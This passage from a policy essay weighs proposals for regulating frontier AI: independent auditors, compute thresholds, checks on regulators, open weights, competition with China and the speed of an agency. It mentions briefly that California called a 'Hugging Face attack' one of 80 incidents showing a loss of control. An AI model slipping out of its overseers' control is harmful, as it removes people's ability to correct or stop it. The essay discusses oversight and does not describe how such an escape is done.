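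Licensed private evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, because the developer would not employ them. But they could come under similar pressure if the developer chose, paid and could replace them.

In drug licensing, the company also runs the trials, but FDA staff examine the data and decide whether the company can sell the drug. Before giving a new drug to people in a trial, a company normally has to submit its plans and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can halt the trial. This waiting period is a closer precedent for reviewing an AI company's internal use of a model than the decision about sale is.

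The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating plants. They work alongside the plant's staff, but the commission employs them and can order a shutdown. Industry fees fund much of the commission's work, but a plant cannot hire a more lenient inspector. An AI agency could use the same arrangement for evaluators embedded in AI companies.

Under the rules of FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, the people mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm or supervising it day to day must register and pass an exam. Registration makes clear whom to call when something goes wrong, though it does not let an outsider stop the algorithm. An AI law could require each training run to have a named supervisor with the power to halt it.

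### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering and blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging startups. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he has since argued that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should not run the company if he really thinks frontier AI could end humanity. That argument questions Amodei's sincerity, but Congress has to judge whether the rules themselves are good.

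The objection about small developers has better evidence. A critic quoted by Hot Air notes that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The critic puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Training with 10²⁷ would cost about $1.4 billion.

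Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The sample bill's threshold makes this harder to believe, but Congress could easily fix that by setting a higher threshold, raising it as computing becomes cheaper, and adding a revenue test like California's. The bill would then not cover a dangerous model that a small company had trained cheaply, so the agency would need some way to add exceptional cases.

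The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the most capable model, since competitors could catch up while it waited. It would not obviously help Anthropic, because it would slow Anthropic down if Anthropic led. Anthropic would gain if Google led, as Amodei's critics could reasonably point out. Congress could ask whichever body became AI's counterpart to the FDA to apply the rule equally, but it should not assume that a proposal is harmless because its author might suffer from it.

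### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but doesn't address how to keep the officials who could shut it off from misusing that power. An official could block one company to help another, or demand a political favour in return for approval. CAISI would be particularly vulnerable to such abuse because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will.

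The best reply is that the government can already do something similar with fewer safeguards, as in June's export-control decision against Anthropic, which the Institute for Law and AI calls unprecedented. A statute could add the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that the present arrangement lacks, and could give the power to a bipartisan commission.

This reply is only partly convincing. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and much of the evidence about a dangerous model would be secret. A new law would also extend the government's power to training and internal use, where it has had little so far. Independent experts with access to the secret evidence could advise the court, but no procedure can guarantee that the government will act honestly.

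### Auditors who know the people they audit

Hot Air claims that Anthropic's outside evaluators are separate from the company only in law, because they share its funders, friends and intellectual movement. It offers little evidence that these ties have changed any particular finding, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts against the strongest version of the claim. But the field is small. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and many people qualified to examine a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one or may want to.

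Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms.

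Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how either the government's testing centre or licensed private groups, called independent verification organisations, could decide whether a model is safe to release. The draft FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use private groups. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry.

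An annual report could expose a problem, but taking the choice of auditor away from the company would do more to prevent one. A levy on revenue could pay for this. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would contribute $50 million a year, five times the testing centre's present budget. The agency could use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Licensing and rotation can't control friendships, so personal ties would remain, but a company could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by choosing a different auditor.

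### Open weights and China

Nobody can recall published weights, so an authority would have to decide before publication. An American agency should demand stronger evidence before an American developer publishes a model's weights than before the developer offers the model as a service. The agency has no comparable power over a developer in China.

This gap matters because Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models almost every month of 2026, and Freedom Bunker reports that American companies rely heavily on these models because they can be up to 30 times cheaper. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host a particular model, which would reduce its use but not stop someone from running a copy at home or abroad. This objection has no good answer for weights that are already public.

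Critics also fear that Amodei's rules would let China overtake the United States. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, though a single index is weak evidence of equal ability. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Two successive 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed and the American company made no other progress.

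Both assumptions are too pessimistic. During the wait, an American developer could keep using its older models for research and use the new one for safety work. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers directly. He believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Export controls do not make Chinese laboratories safer. Thirty-three researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards recursive self-improvement in September, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. An American authority can reduce the danger from American models and perhaps make an international agreement easier to negotiate, but it cannot replace one. Nobody has yet shown how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance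 with such an agreement.

### Can an agency keep up?

Regulation often moves more slowly than AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. Courts are not much faster. California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

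The effect of a deadline for the agency depends on what happens when the agency misses it. The institute examined one proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before release but would let developers proceed if the evaluation was late. Under such a rule, a company could benefit if the agency had too few staff to finish on time. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an underfunded agency could keep useful models off the market without giving a reason.

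The default should probably depend on the risk. A minor update to a model below the lowest threshold could go ahead unless the agency objected within a few days. If a model crossed a new threshold, the developer would have to wait for officials to decide and keep the model on isolated machines until then. Companies would then have a reason to support a larger budget for the agency, since delays would cost them money.

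Embedded evaluators could save more time than any deadline, because they would already know the company's systems when a request arrived. They could also alert the agency on the day something went wrong. For an incident like the one on 27 June, the agency would need a duty officer who could order a temporary halt that night, and it would have to give the company a hearing within days. Amodei's outline would allow such a rule, but Congress would have to write it.
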